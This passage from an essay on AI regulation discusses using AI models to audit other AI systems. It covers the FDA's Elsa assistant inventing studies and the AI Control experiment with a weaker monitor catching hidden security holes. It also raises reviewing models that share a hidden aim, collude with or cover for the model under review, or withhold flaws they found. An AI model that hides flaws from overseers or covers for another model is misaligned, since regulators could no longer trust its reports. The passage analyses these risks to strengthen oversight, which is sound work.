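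After a huge fraud brought down the energy company Enron in 2001, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board to inspect the firms that audit American listed companies. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinion in 46% of the audits inspected. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Even so, inspectors can find a lot of poor work without redoing everything. Two decades of inspection have not made such work rare in an industry where companies still choose and pay their auditors.

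Private auditing can therefore keep the incentive Hibbard described, but the state has to do more than license auditors. It must either choose the auditors or make their income independent of their verdicts, and it must also test the auditors and block any release that fails its audit. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. A government that only made audits mandatory would risk getting the kind of reports that Gujarat's regulator used to receive.

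### Hibbard's machines that check machines

Hibbard's answer to a shortage of capable reviewers was to rely on AIs. Once people had safe AIs, he wrote in May 2003, "we can trust them to design other safe AIs with greater intelligence". He also expected a safe AI to seek peer review by having another, "independently-designed" AI check its work. Regulators would never have to understand the most intelligent machines, because slightly less intelligent ones would have judged them safe.

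This is an argument by induction. It needs a first AI that people have established to be safe without help from other AIs, so it still depends on whether designers can demonstrate safety at all. It also needs each later check to be reliable, and the risk of error accumulates. If each generation has a 95% chance of checking the next correctly, the chance that ten checks in a row are all correct is about 60%. Hibbard's proposal for a second, independently designed checker would help, provided that the two checkers did not make the same mistakes.

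A more modest version is attractive today. A government could use AI models as assistants and leave the decisions to people. The models can read a million pages without tiring, and they read better with each generation, which makes them the only kind of reviewer that improves as fast as the systems under review.

### What AI has done for regulators so far

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an AI assistant that summarises reports of side effects, compares drug labels and helps choose factories for inspection. One official who had tried AI in a pilot said the tool took minutes to do some review tasks that used to take three days. By December, the agency said more than 70% of its staff were using Elsa voluntarily.

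In July 2025, FDA employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones, and one said that anything they had no time to double-check was unreliable. The agency's head of AI acknowledged that Elsa, like other language models, could make things up. These complaints are anecdotes, as is an official's report that Elsa saved three days. To know whether the tool is worth using, the FDA would need to count reviewers' errors with and without it and measure how long they spend checking its answers.

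In early 2024, Australia's securities regulator had staff and an AI model, Llama 2, summarise the same five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Assessors marked the summaries without knowing that a machine had written some of them. The staff earned 81% of the available marks and the model 47%. Llama 2 was released in 2023 and current models would do far better, but the method is still the right one, and a regulator could repeat it cheaply with every new model.

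AI has done better at finding faults in computer code, where people can check each claim. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise programs that ChatGPT had written. People inserted bugs into some of the programs so the researchers would know what there was to find. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported problems that did not exist. Reviewers working with the critic caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false problems. The best arrangement for a review office is probably to have the AI search for faults and a person discard the false reports.

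### When the reviewing model comes from the company under review

A regulator that uses AI to review AI must trust the reviewing model, and the best models come from the companies it is reviewing. The FDA's tool was built on Anthropic's Claude, which caused little difficulty because Anthropic does not sell medicines. The problem would be greater if an AI regulator used Claude to review Anthropic's safety case. If the newest Claude had a hidden aim that Anthropic had missed, the older Claude reviewing it might share that aim, or miss it for the same reason Anthropic did.

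METR had a mild version of this problem at OpenAI, where a model that had done some of the rogue activity also did most of the reading of the evidence. Nothing suggests that the model was covering up for the others, but an investigator would still prefer a main reader that had not taken part in the events, if one were available.

Models from a different company are an alternative, but they are less independent than they look. Shashwat Goel and colleagues found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) that models acting as judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers accounted for differences in ability. The mistakes also became more alike as the models improved. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared hundreds of models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). In one set of results, two models that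 both got a question wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. This happened even between models from different companies, which often train on much the same text.

Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second opinion. Suppose two AI models review a safety case and each misses 30% of the flaws. If their mistakes were independent, 9% of the flaws would get past both. If the second model instead missed 60% of what the first had missed, 18% would get past both. Two reviewers would still be better than one, but a regulator who assumed independence would expect half as many missed flaws as there were.

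A regulator could also rely on an older, weaker model that people have had longer to study and that is probably incapable of elaborate deception. Ryan Greenblatt, Buck Shlegeris and colleagues tested this approach in *AI Control* (2023). They had GPT-4 write programs and sometimes try to hide a security hole in one. GPT-3.5, a weaker model, rated how suspicious each program looked, and people examined only the most suspicious. This caught more of the holes than spending the same human effort on programs chosen at random. But the older model falls further behind with each release. At the rate METR measures, a six-month-old model can manage tasks only about a third as long as the newest one can.

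The circularity matters least when the regulator can check the reviewing model's answer without trusting the model. If the model reports that a certain request gets past a designer's filters, a person can type the request and see whether it does. If it writes a formal proof about a piece of software, a proof checker can verify the proof.

An AI reviewer's approval deserves much less trust than its objections. When the model reports "no problems found", it may have searched well and found nothing, searched badly, or found a problem and not reported it, and its answer looks the same in all three cases. Planted flaws would help here too, provided the model could not tell them from real ones, but they would not make its approval as trustworthy as its objections.

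People would therefore still have to decide whether the evidence was sufficient, but they could decide sooner. Suppose that reviewers spend 1,200 of the 2,000 hours in a thorough review reading and searching, and that AI tools cut this part to 300 hours, including the time people spend checking the results. The review then takes 1,100 hours. If the EU's unit of 36 people spent half their time on reviews, it could do 26 a year instead of 14. Weighing the designer's argument would still take the other 800 hours, and better AI models may lengthen this part by giving reviewers more evidence to weigh.
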